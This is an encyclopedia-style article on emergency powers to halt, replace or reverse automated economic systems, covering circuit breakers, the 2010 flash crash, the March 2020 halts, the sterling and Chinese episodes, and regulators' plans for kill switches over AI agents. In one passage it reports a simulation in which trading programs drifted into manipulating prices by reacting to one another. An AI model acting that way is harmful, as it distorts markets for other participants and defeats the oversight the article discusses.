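# Emergency override authority over automated economic systems

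## Automated economic systems and the ways to override them

Emergency override authority is the power to stop, replace, fund or reverse an automated economic system when letting it run would do serious damage. These systems are software that sets prices, matches trades, moves money or allocates resources without a person approving each step, as in stock exchanges, payment networks and wholesale electricity markets. The power matters in a systemic shock, a disturbance that spreads between firms or markets and threatens services the wider economy needs, such as payments, credit or electricity. Exchanges, grid operators and central banks have all used some form of override. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own, such as placing orders or making payments, now raise the question of who should hold similar powers over them.

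### What there is to override

A stock exchange runs on a matching engine, a program that keeps a list of offers to buy and sell. When a buyer's price meets a seller's, the engine makes the trade, taking the best price first and, at equal prices, usually the earliest order. This procedure doesn't check whether the price makes sense, so exchanges have to add that check separately.

Trading algorithms belong to the brokers and funds that send the orders. A fund might instruct one to sell 100,000 shares over an afternoon while keeping its sales to a tenth of the market's total volume. The instruction is sensible on a quiet day, but if panic elsewhere doubles the volume, the program doubles its rate of selling.

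In wholesale electricity markets, the grid operator's software collects offers from power stations and, typically every five minutes, picks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the lines. If demand is 1,000 megawatts, and one group of stations offers 600 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour while another offers 500 at $50, the software takes all 600 megawatts from the first group and 400 from the second. In most such markets, all the selected stations are then paid $50 per megawatt-hour.

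Lending protocols are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. They lend crypto-assets against collateral and sell the collateral, without a loan officer's decision, when its value drops too far. If a protocol allows a debt of at most 80% of the collateral's value, a borrower who owes $75 loses some or all of the collateral once it is worth less than $93.75.

Fiscal rules are more often written in law than in code, but they too use a formula to determine the result. Some raise pensions with inflation and others cap government borrowing at a set share of national output. Officials apply the result whether or not it suits that year's conditions.

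AI agents are harder to predict than any of these. A conventional trading algorithm follows a procedure that somebody wrote and tested. An agent built on a large language model works out its own steps towards a goal, and its owner cannot list beforehand everything it might do. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, treats this as a main obstacle to using such agents in trading. In the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Committee pointed to the difficulty of anticipating their outputs and of setting bounds on them while markets change.

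### How far AI agents act on their own in late 2026

Software already does much of the trading in large markets, but AI agents do very little of it. The most careful count comes from the UK, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. Firms could report several uses. 80% used agents to support decisions that people then took, 46% let agents act within predefined rules, and 22% let them act but required human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used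 agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year.

The UK survey's sample is small and its answers are self-reported. Other surveys give much higher figures. The trade site CIO Dive cited a June report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, or about 58% of all firms, against 2% in the UK survey. Most of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, since a firm whose agent files a form within fixed rules could report "autonomy" and still fall far short of the regulators' top category. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warned that without a clear definition readers should treat claims of adoption sceptically. The UK survey is the better guide here because it separates the grades of autonomy and includes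 direct questions about trades and payments.

The other evidence on trading agrees with it. In July, the committee assessed that trading firms use the more autonomous systems for research, coding support and surveillance, but not for fully autonomous trading. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, described large US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management, but an agent can work on a trading desk without having the authority to trade.

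Payments are at a similar stage, though firms are pushing harder to automate them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' conference in June that shoppers and merchants had so far mainly used agents to recommend purchases, while people still made the payment. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, added that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to book and pay for a holiday.

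Much of the evidence on automated cash management, the work of keeping enough money in the right account at the right time, is experimental. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, tested a ChatGPT reasoning model with no special training on simulated payments. The model acted as a bank's cash manager in a system where banks settle large payments with one another in real time, and had to choose between holding costly idle money and delaying payments. Across scenarios that included sudden shortages and competing priorities, it kept precautionary reserves, paid urgent items first and balanced cost against delay much as a prudent manager would. The researchers called for regulatory safeguards and human oversight before anyone relied on such a system. In a September 2025 survey by PYMNTS Intelligence, none of the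 chief financial officers was ready to grant agents substantial or full autonomy, though some will have changed their minds since.

Claims beyond this are forecasts, and they conflict. Breeden expects finance to become more autonomous quickly. The human traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, disagree, citing the risk of rogue agents. Consumer agents that move idle cash to whichever account pays more were a prediction in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), and the Financial Policy Committee was still discussing their effects as a possibility in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considers agents' role in systemically important functions limited today. It is concerned that widespread use would speed up deposit movements,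 leaving banks and regulators less time to respond to a run.

### Why approving each action is no substitute

People still approve most of what agents propose in markets and payments, and a rule could require that this continue. Human approval is a real safeguard as long as firms accept the slower pace, but it fails once they use agents for their speed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, observes that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time and guardrails must be in place beforehand. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a second and a clerk needs ten seconds to judge each one, reviewing that second of work takes nearly three hours. In practice the clerk would either bring the business to a halt or approve decisions without reading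 them.

A firm that requires human approval only for large or unusual actions would catch one mistaken payment of £50 million but miss ten thousand mistaken payments of £5,000, which add up to the same sum.

Human approval of individual actions also misses dangers that come from many systems acting together. The person at one bank who approves a sale cannot see that forty other banks' agents are proposing the same sale on the same signal. The Financial Policy Committee made this point about liquidity pressures, which Business Quarter notes could arise even where each system does what its owner intended. In a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school, which 凤凰网 also describes, trading programs that never communicated drifted into manipulating prices by responding to one another's moves. Each order in such a sequence may look normal on its own. Breeden concluded that relying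 on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

People's job is instead to set limits in advance and to intervene in the system as a whole when those limits fail.

### Five kinds of override

An override is any act by which an authorised party stops, replaces, funds or reverses an automated economic system. In practice, overrides take five forms.

| Kind of override | Illustration |
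|---|---|
| Pause the system | US exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 index had fallen 7%. |
| Disconnect a participant | An exchange cancels the orders of a broker whose program has gone wrong and refuses new ones. |
| Run it by hand | In June 2022 Australia's electricity market operator suspended the national spot market and directed power stations to generate. |
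| Supply money | In September 2022 the Bank of England bought government bonds after calls for collateral had forced pension funds into a spiral of selling. |
| Reverse its results | After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse and recovery in US share prices, exchanges and the regulator FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades. |

Each kind of override suits a different fault. Disconnection is the narrowest, and works when one participant is the problem and everybody else can carry on. If the system is producing bad results for all its users, the operator has to pause it or take over its work. Supplying money helps when the software is working as its designers intended but users have run out of cash to make the payments it requires, as the pension funds had. Reversal is used after the harm has happened, and it takes something away from whoever was on the other side of the trade.

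For AI agents, disconnection gets most of the attention. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September. Some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. But an authority has to know which agent to disconnect or whose transaction to reverse. According to Business Quarter, institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, which customer or organisation it represented, and what authority it had. Without records of these details, an authority that wants to stop one faulty agent may have to shut out all of them.

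### Why the system cannot simply stay off

Pausing an automated economic system is easier than keeping it paused. Electricity supply must match demand at every moment, so if the dispatch software stops, someone must take over immediately. If a payment system closes on a Friday, firms don't receive the money they were going to use for wages. Pausing a lending protocol can add to the damage, because collateral prices keep falling on other markets while borrowers cannot add collateral, and the program sells their collateral when it resumes.

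Shared suppliers make this worse. In the UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' reported cloud and computing relationships, and outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material. Only 24% of firms, according to 凤凰网, said they understood those outside systems in depth. Turning off one supplier therefore shuts down part of the operations of many banks, most of which could not say precisely what they had lost. The Financial Policy Committee's July analysis of cyber risk includes the precautionary shutdown of a shared service as one way disruption could spread across firms.

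An override that stops a system needs a replacement ready. The committee has raised the idea of a "stand-in facility" that would deliver a minimum level of service while the main system is down. Breeden floated two more demanding options. Key firms might have to keep a completely separate backup, or be able to rebuild a compromised core system quickly from bare hardware. Alternatively, one institution could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022. All of these options cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and she left open whether regulators should require them.

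### What a design has to settle

Any override power has to answer five questions before the emergency, because there will be no time to argue about them during it.

A trigger is the condition under which an override may or must be used. It can be a number, such as a 7% fall in an index, or an official's judgment that markets have become disorderly. A numerical trigger takes effect instantly and is predictable, while an official can consider things the number leaves out. Either can produce a false alarm (an unnecessary override) or a missed alarm (no override when one was needed). Setting a trigger based on AI agents' collective behaviour would first require regulators to measure that behaviour, and the Financial Policy Committee has asked whether they have the visibility and indicators to monitor it.

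Someone has to decide whether to override an automated system. The system's operator is closest to it and can act fastest, but an exchange earns money from trading and may hesitate to stop it. A central bank or ministry knows more about the wider economy but less about the system itself. A circuit breaker halts trading automatically, so whoever wrote its rule has made the decision in advance.

Override authority also needs a defined scope. Authority to pause a market does not imply authority to cancel trades already made in it, and authority to disconnect one firm should not extend to its competitors. A wider scope lets the holder do more in an unforeseen crisis, but it also increases the harm that a mistaken or self-interested holder can do.

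An override can be reviewed before or after it is used. Under a two-key rule, two separate bodies must agree before anyone uses the override power, which guards against abuse but causes delay. A fifteen-minute halt leaves no time for this, so a regulator, a court or a legislature has to review fast overrides afterwards. That review is of little use unless whoever used the power had to record their reasons at the time.

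Last, the power needs an end date, because users adapt to emergency measures. Banks come to count on the lending, and generators on the directed price. Under a sunset clause, a measure lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, so those who want to continue it have to make the case. When the Bank of England announced its bond purchases on 28 September 2022, it said they would end on 14 October, and they did.

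## Trading halts and what a pause does

A trading halt stops a market without setting a price or moving any money. It suits a market that is falling because buyers have briefly withdrawn, since a short stop gives them time to return. The best-known example is the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, and the main account of it is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, wrote it together and released their final findings on 30 September 2010.

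### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Buyers and sellers agree today on a price for the index at a later date, so the contract's price normally stays very close to that of the shares in the index. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of orders waiting to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.

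At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours the last time the company sold that many contracts, when traders and several programs shared the work.

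High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds or less, bought many of the contracts sold early on. They don't hold large positions for long, so from 2:41 they sold too, and contracts passed quickly from one firm to another. This raised trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it set its pace by volume. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds those shares, which spread the fall to the share market. In four and a half minutes the E-Mini lost 5% and SPY 6%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings.

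Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the fund. Longer-term buyers took about 50,000, leaving about 30,000 that nobody wanted to keep. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

Then, in about half a second, the E-Mini's price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, on the sale of 1,100 contracts worth less than $60 million. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME's parent company, gave these figures to a Senate committee two weeks later. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond. At 2:45:28 CME's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon rose, although the fund's program kept selling until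 about 2:51.

### How five seconds could help

The control that fired was CME's "stop logic", which guards against chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. When buyers are scarce, one such sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next. When the software detects this danger, the market goes into a "reserve" state, in which traders can enter, change or cancel orders but none trade, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), an educational body for the futures industry.

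Five seconds is too short for a person to read the news and form a view, but it is long enough for firms' software to recalculate prices and post new orders to buy. Those orders could build up during the pause because no sales were using them, so when trading restarted there were enough buyers to absorb the selling. The best evidence for this explanation is that the fund's own program sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than it had sold before, and the price still rose.

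It is less clear how much of that return the pause caused. CME Group (2010) described the pause as "ultimately leading to the market rally", but CME designed the control and runs the market, so it had reason to claim credit. The CFTC and SEC staff noted only that selling pressure eased in those seconds and buying interest grew.

Better data from that day would still not show whether the pause caused the rebound. Stop logic fires only when the price has just dropped sharply through a nearly empty list of orders, and on 6 May it fired exactly at the day's low. Prices often rebound after such drops anyway, because anyone who thought the earlier price was fair can now buy for less, in this case 5% less than at 2:40.

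Other markets have turned around without a halt. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year US government bond swung through a range of 0.37 percentage points and came most of the way back. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that no trading halt interrupted CME's Treasury futures. In August 2015 the New Zealand dollar fell about 10% against the yen in two minutes and recovered the whole loss within 35 minutes, and the BIS could not identify a clear stabilising force. These cases make it likely that the E-Mini would eventually have recovered without a pause, but they don't show how much further it would have fallen first. The pause may have prevented that further fall.

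### Why single stocks stayed in disorder

The share market had no common pause on 6 May, but many trading firms paused individually. Their systems were programmed to stop when prices moved too far or data looked wrong, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. This is prudent for a single firm, but when many firms do it within the same minute, buyers withdraw while the orders to sell remain.

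Some of those orders were to sell at any available price. With real buyers gone, they matched "stub quotes", token bids as low as a cent that market makers had posted only to meet a requirement to quote a price. About two minutes after the futures market had begun to recover, shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from around $30 to a cent within seconds.

The damage was severe but limited to a small share of trades. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Exchanges later cancelled trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. By 3:00 most prices were back to normal.

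A trading halt that applies to everyone stops both buyers and sellers and gives them time to find each other. When one firm pauses on its own, it withdraws only its own orders, which in a falling market are mostly bids. The controls that regulators and exchanges introduced after 2010 are meant to apply a common rule before firms apply their own.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Within weeks of the Flash Crash, exchanges agreed on a stopgap. They would halt any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if it rose or fell 10% within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* described. But a share could still trade at a cent and only then set off the halt.

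Limit up-limit down, which replaced it, blocks the bad trade itself. A central data system calculates each stock's average price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it, 5% either way for most large companies and wider for smaller or cheaper stocks. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only between $38 and $42. An order to sell at any price can't be filled at one cent, however many buyers have withdrawn. If sellers offer shares at $38 and buyers don't take them all within 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. Ordinary price moves don't stop trading, and the band moves with the average when a stock really is losing value.

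The system began as a pilot on 8 April 2013 and, after six extensions, became permanent under the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). The exchanges that run it concluded in the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that the bands needed no recalibration. The bands do need to cover longer hours, because US exchanges expect to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026. Fewer people trade at night, so a given order moves the price further. The SEC (2026) has approved overnight price bands, which the exchanges will introduce in two phases.

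US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. The stated aim was to give investors more information and more time to assess it, according to Connault's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, an article from the exchange IEX. The breakers did not trigger in May 2010, when the market fell 9%, because the lowest threshold was 10%. In 2012 the SEC approved new thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, measured on the S&P 500 against the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops all share and share-option trading for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

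### How a market reopens

Halts of this kind end in a reopening auction. While trading is stopped, the exchange keeps accepting orders without matching them. It then executes all the auction's trades at the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers have ordered 300 shares at up to $50, 400 at up to $49 and 500 at up to $48, while sellers have offered 400 at $47 or more, 500 at $48 or more and 300 at $49 or more. The auction price is $48, at which 900 shares trade.

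| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would sell | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 |
| $49 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 |
| $48 | 1,200 | 900 | 900 |
| $47 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |

The stock reopens at $48. Even the seller who would have taken $47 gets $48, and because the auction gathers orders over minutes, nobody gains from arriving a millisecond earlier. In continuous trading, the same orders would come in one at a time, and a large sale that arrived before most of the buyers would fill against whatever bids were there, at lower and lower prices.

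In South Korea, when the KOSPI, the main share index, falls 8% or 15%, trading stops for 20 minutes and a 10-minute single-price auction follows, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). In the US, each stock reopens on its home exchange before other exchanges resume trading it. On the New York Stock Exchange, a designated market maker, a firm with a duty to supply orders when others don't, helps run the reopening auction.

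### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 thresholds went unused for almost eight years, until the Covid-19 pandemic, when falls of 7% triggered four halts within two weeks. The times and prices below come from two sources. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) is a study by the exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading firms. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the circuit breakers permanent.

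| Day | Halt began (a.m./p.m.) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked as designed, stopping trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds and some 900,000 series of options. After each halt ended, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes and all others within 30. Reopening was quickest on 18 March, when every stock had been trading for hours and firms had recently been through three halts. Stocks did worse when they had no fresh price to start from. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had held an opening auction, and that day had the most single-stock pauses after trading resumed.

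The weak point was coordination between the stock and futures markets. CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff waited to hear about the halt on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 futures and futures-option contracts traded in that minute, and CME let those trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the market after the halts began.

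Before the market opened on 9, 12 and 16 March, E-Mini futures also fell 5%, the overnight limit, below which they could not trade. Share traders use overnight futures to judge where the market will open, but on those mornings the futures price was stuck at minus 5% when the true level was lower. CME has since widened the limit to 7%, and after a 15-minute halt it now restarts futures five minutes before shares, so that traders have a current futures price for the reopening auctions.

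There is disagreement about whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because prices were less volatile after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the trade body for stock exchanges, took a similar view in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving almost no earlier trading for comparison, and share prices nearly always swing most at the opening and settle later in the morning. Some stocks became more volatile after trading resumed.

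The SEC's reading is safer because it had no stake in the answer and objected to the study's method. The index also fell below the halt level after all four restarts. The Working Group itself took this as a sign that there had been no magnet effect, in which thresholds pull prices towards them. It also shows that a 15-minute halt did not reverse a fall that investors had reasons for.

### When only one market stops

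In March 2020, US regulators and exchanges could act together to halt nearly all trading in the same shares. Currency trading has no such arrangement, and the sterling flash crash of 7 October 2016 showed the risk of one venue halting alone.

Sterling began to fall just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. In the eight seconds from 00:07:03 it dropped from $1.2600 to $1.2494. The selling was heavy but orderly, and the gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed. At 00:07:15 CME's software paused trading in its sterling futures for ten seconds because the price had moved too fast. Trading continued in the spot market, where the currency itself is bought and sold, but in that same second the gap between buying and selling prices there widened sharply.

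By 00:07:34 sterling was at $1.20, and several electronic platforms had no orders left to buy it. Seven seconds later someone sold at $1.1491, almost 9% below the starting price. Futures had meanwhile reached their lower limit for the day, equivalent to about $1.22, so CME could not show a price close to the spot price. A two-minute halt followed at 00:09:29, and another ten-second pause at 00:11:57. By about 00:20 sterling had settled roughly 2.2% below where it began.

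CME handled only about 5–10% of sterling trading, but some firms' programs use its futures prices to check their own quotes, and use the futures to offset risk from currency they have just bought. The halt removed both, which gave those programs reason to widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or stop quoting. Several firms withdrew for between two and 30 minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to return. The two main spot platforms had no circuit breakers to restrain selling in the meantime.

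The BIS group could not separate the effect of the CME pause from that of the steep fall just before it, and suggested only that the halts may have made the disorder worse. Banks that had sold currency options also had to sell pounds as sterling fell, to limit their losses. That hedging and customers' stop-loss orders could together have produced up to £3.5 billion of sales, compared with just over £2 billion that actually traded on CME and the largest spot platform in those ten minutes.

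In May 2010 CME had also paused futures while the related market kept trading, and prices recovered. The outcomes probably differed partly because of the length of the halts. The E-Mini stopped once, for five seconds, while sterling futures were halted or at their limit for more than four minutes. The E-Mini also set the price of the index, and shares followed it. Sterling futures follow a much larger spot market, so halting them removed price information while selling continued there.

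A joint halt in the pound would need someone with authority over the whole market, and nobody has it. Spot platforms have no obligation to install circuit breakers, and trading runs around the clock across many countries. US shares do have coordinated halts, but the rules don't apply before the market opens. The trading firm Optiver argued in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the coordination should extend to those hours.

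### Losses and debts that a halt leaves in place

A halt can bring buyers back only if they are willing to buy at something near the old price. On 27 October 1997, the first US market-wide halt stopped trading for 30 minutes after the Dow had fallen 350 points. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of US financial regulators, told Congress that prices fell quickly when the market reopened, setting off the next circuit breaker at 554 points down. In South Korea, many investors still wanted to sell after halts had given them time to think. The KOSPI's halt on 28 July 2026 came amid heavy selling of semiconductor shares. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that investors who doubted that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off sold again the next day, and the index triggered the breaker for the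 eighth time that year. Silva (2026), in *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, reported another halt on 15 October, which also affected the smaller Kosdaq market.

A shortage of cash is a worse problem, because a halt can add to it. A fund that has bought $100 million of index futures owes about $7 million after a 7% fall, whether or not trading stops for 15 minutes. If it had planned to raise the money by selling shares, it can't do so during the halt. In September 2022, British pension funds needed the Bank of England's money. Stopping the bond market would have left them with the same calls for collateral and no way to sell.

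On 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank stopped holding the franc down against the euro, and the currency rose about 41% in 20 minutes. CME halted trading, and the BIS group lists that halt among the factors that amplified the move. The group says the central bank steadied the market by offering to trade within a range of prices, which gave other traders the confidence to return.

A trading halt cannot fix insolvency, where a firm's debts exceed what it owns. Nasdaq halted trading in the shares of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on the morning of 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The halt did not prevent depositors from asking for the rest of their money, and regulators closed the bank later that morning.

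## Choosing a trigger

Every trigger for an emergency override will sometimes be wrong, either halting healthy markets because it is too sensitive or letting real damage continue because it is not sensitive enough. Whoever sets the trigger has to judge which error does more harm, and how much more.

### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose an alarm has gone off, and the chance that it signals a true emergency is p. Let F be the cost of a needless override, and M the harm that an override would prevent in a true emergency. Acting wastes F with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

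p > F / (F + M)

If missing an emergency does as much harm as a false alarm, the holder of the power should act only when an emergency is more likely than not. If missing one does 19 times as much harm, the threshold falls to a 5% probability.

The chance p is usually far lower than the alarm's accuracy suggests, because emergencies are rare. Suppose they happen on one day in 1,000, and an alarm detects 95% of them but also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, the alarm detects 95 of the 100 emergencies and goes off on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, signal a real emergency. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

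Making this alarm more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught all 100 emergencies, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 1% of ordinary days to 0.1% would make almost half of its alerts correct. Adding a second alarm of the same quality instead, and acting only when both go off, would raise the figure to 90% but miss five more emergencies. The 90% figure assumes that the two alarms make their mistakes independently, but in a falling market most indicators move together.

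M is also smaller than the emergency's total damage because it covers only the damage the override would prevent. A trading halt does little for a fund that owes cash, so M can be close to zero even in a grave crisis. *The Double-Edged Sword of Short-Selling Bans* (2026) models a regulator who can ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). The regulator considers a ban only when the perceived chance of a sharp fall passes a threshold, and the decision then also depends on how the ban would change prices.

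Different overrides should require different levels of certainty, even in the same emergency. If failing to act in a real emergency does 19 units of harm and a needless five-second pause does 1, pausing is justified when the chance of a real emergency is above 5%. If needlessly closing the market for the day does 19 units of harm, closing it is justified only when that chance is above 50%.

### Fixed numbers and human judgement

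Nobody can calculate p by hand during a crash, so most markets use a proxy, such as the fall in an index. The main alternatives are to leave the decision to an official, or to start a short pause automatically when the proxy reaches a set level and have an official decide what follows.

| Trigger | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | As fast as the data and software allow | High | Low, because traders know where the line is |
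| Official's judgement | Minutes or longer | Low | Higher, though firms can guess or lobby |
| Number first, then an official | Fast for the pause, slower for anything longer | High for the pause only | Low for the pause, higher for what follows |

Even copying the share market's halts by hand took CME's staff about a minute in March 2020.

People can game a fixed numerical trigger by adjusting their behaviour to stay just short of it. Singapore's wholesale electricity market has a normal price ceiling of 4,500 Singapore dollars per megawatt-hour, which drops to a much lower level once the moving average price passes a trigger. *Empirical Validation of a Dual-Defense Mechanism Reshaping Wholesale Electricity Price Dynamics* (2026) points out that bidders therefore have reason to bid lower as the average nears the trigger, to delay the lower ceiling. Customers gain a little from the lower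 bids, but the average can then stay just under the trigger for a long time, so the lower ceiling never takes effect.

Fixed rules also treat real news and panic alike. Winkelmann (2025) studied E-Mini futures and found that trading interruptions delayed the move to a new price and that prices then overshot. He weighs these drawbacks against the appeal of a simple, transparent rule.

### Wrong alarms on 24 August 2015

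On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices plunged at the open amid fears of a severe slowdown in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in single securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Bats, an exchange operator, put the figure at 1,529 in Markets Media's *Exchanges plan erroneous revamp*. By the SEC's count, 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds), an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none.

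A fund's fair price depends on the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, which ran part of its opening by hand, so traders who would normally buy an underpriced fund had less information about its value. According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the volume of visible orders in exchange-traded products was more than 90% below its usual level for those minutes. But missing share prices can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

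The same price bands missed some of the worst falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies dropped more than 20% below Friday's close soon after they opened, and trading was paused in only one of the six.

The market-wide breaker never fired. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, was down 7.8% by 9:35, past the 7% at which all trading stops. But the trigger uses the official index, which was down only 5.2% at its lowest. The index uses each share's last price on its home exchange, so shares that had not yet started trading in New York still counted at Friday's closing price. By 9:35, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there had started trading.

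SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, so the lack of a halt probably did little harm to the market as a whole, but people who sold at 9:35 sold near the day's low. Lowering the threshold would have been the wrong fix, because the number the trigger relied on was out of date.

After 24 August, NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed reviewing the price bands and adding a market-wide trigger based on the number of halted securities. That number would have been high that day, and it can be calculated without an index. In January 2017 the SEC approved a new procedure for reopening after a single-stock pause (Federal Register, 2017).

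### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day.

China's stock market circuit breaker halted trading on its first day in force, 4 January 2016. The index it tracked fell 5% at 13:12, and trading stopped until 13:27, according to a notice from Hong Kong's exchange (HKEX, *關於實施指數熔斷的公告*, 2016). Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7% (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2017). The next morning, a spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the rule, saying that it had provided some cooling-off and that the market needed time to adapt (Science and Technology Daily,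 *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制*, 2016).

On 7 January the index had fallen 5% by 9:42, twelve minutes after the opening. Trading restarted at 9:57, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), and closed for the day from 9:58, according to a further HKEX notice, which left investors about a quarter of an hour of trading that day. Tang (2016), reporting in the Chinese press, wrote that the index had actually fallen 5.38% and 7.21% at the two halts, because trades continued while the exchanges computed the index and stopped their systems.

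The commission suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect" (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since 31 December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

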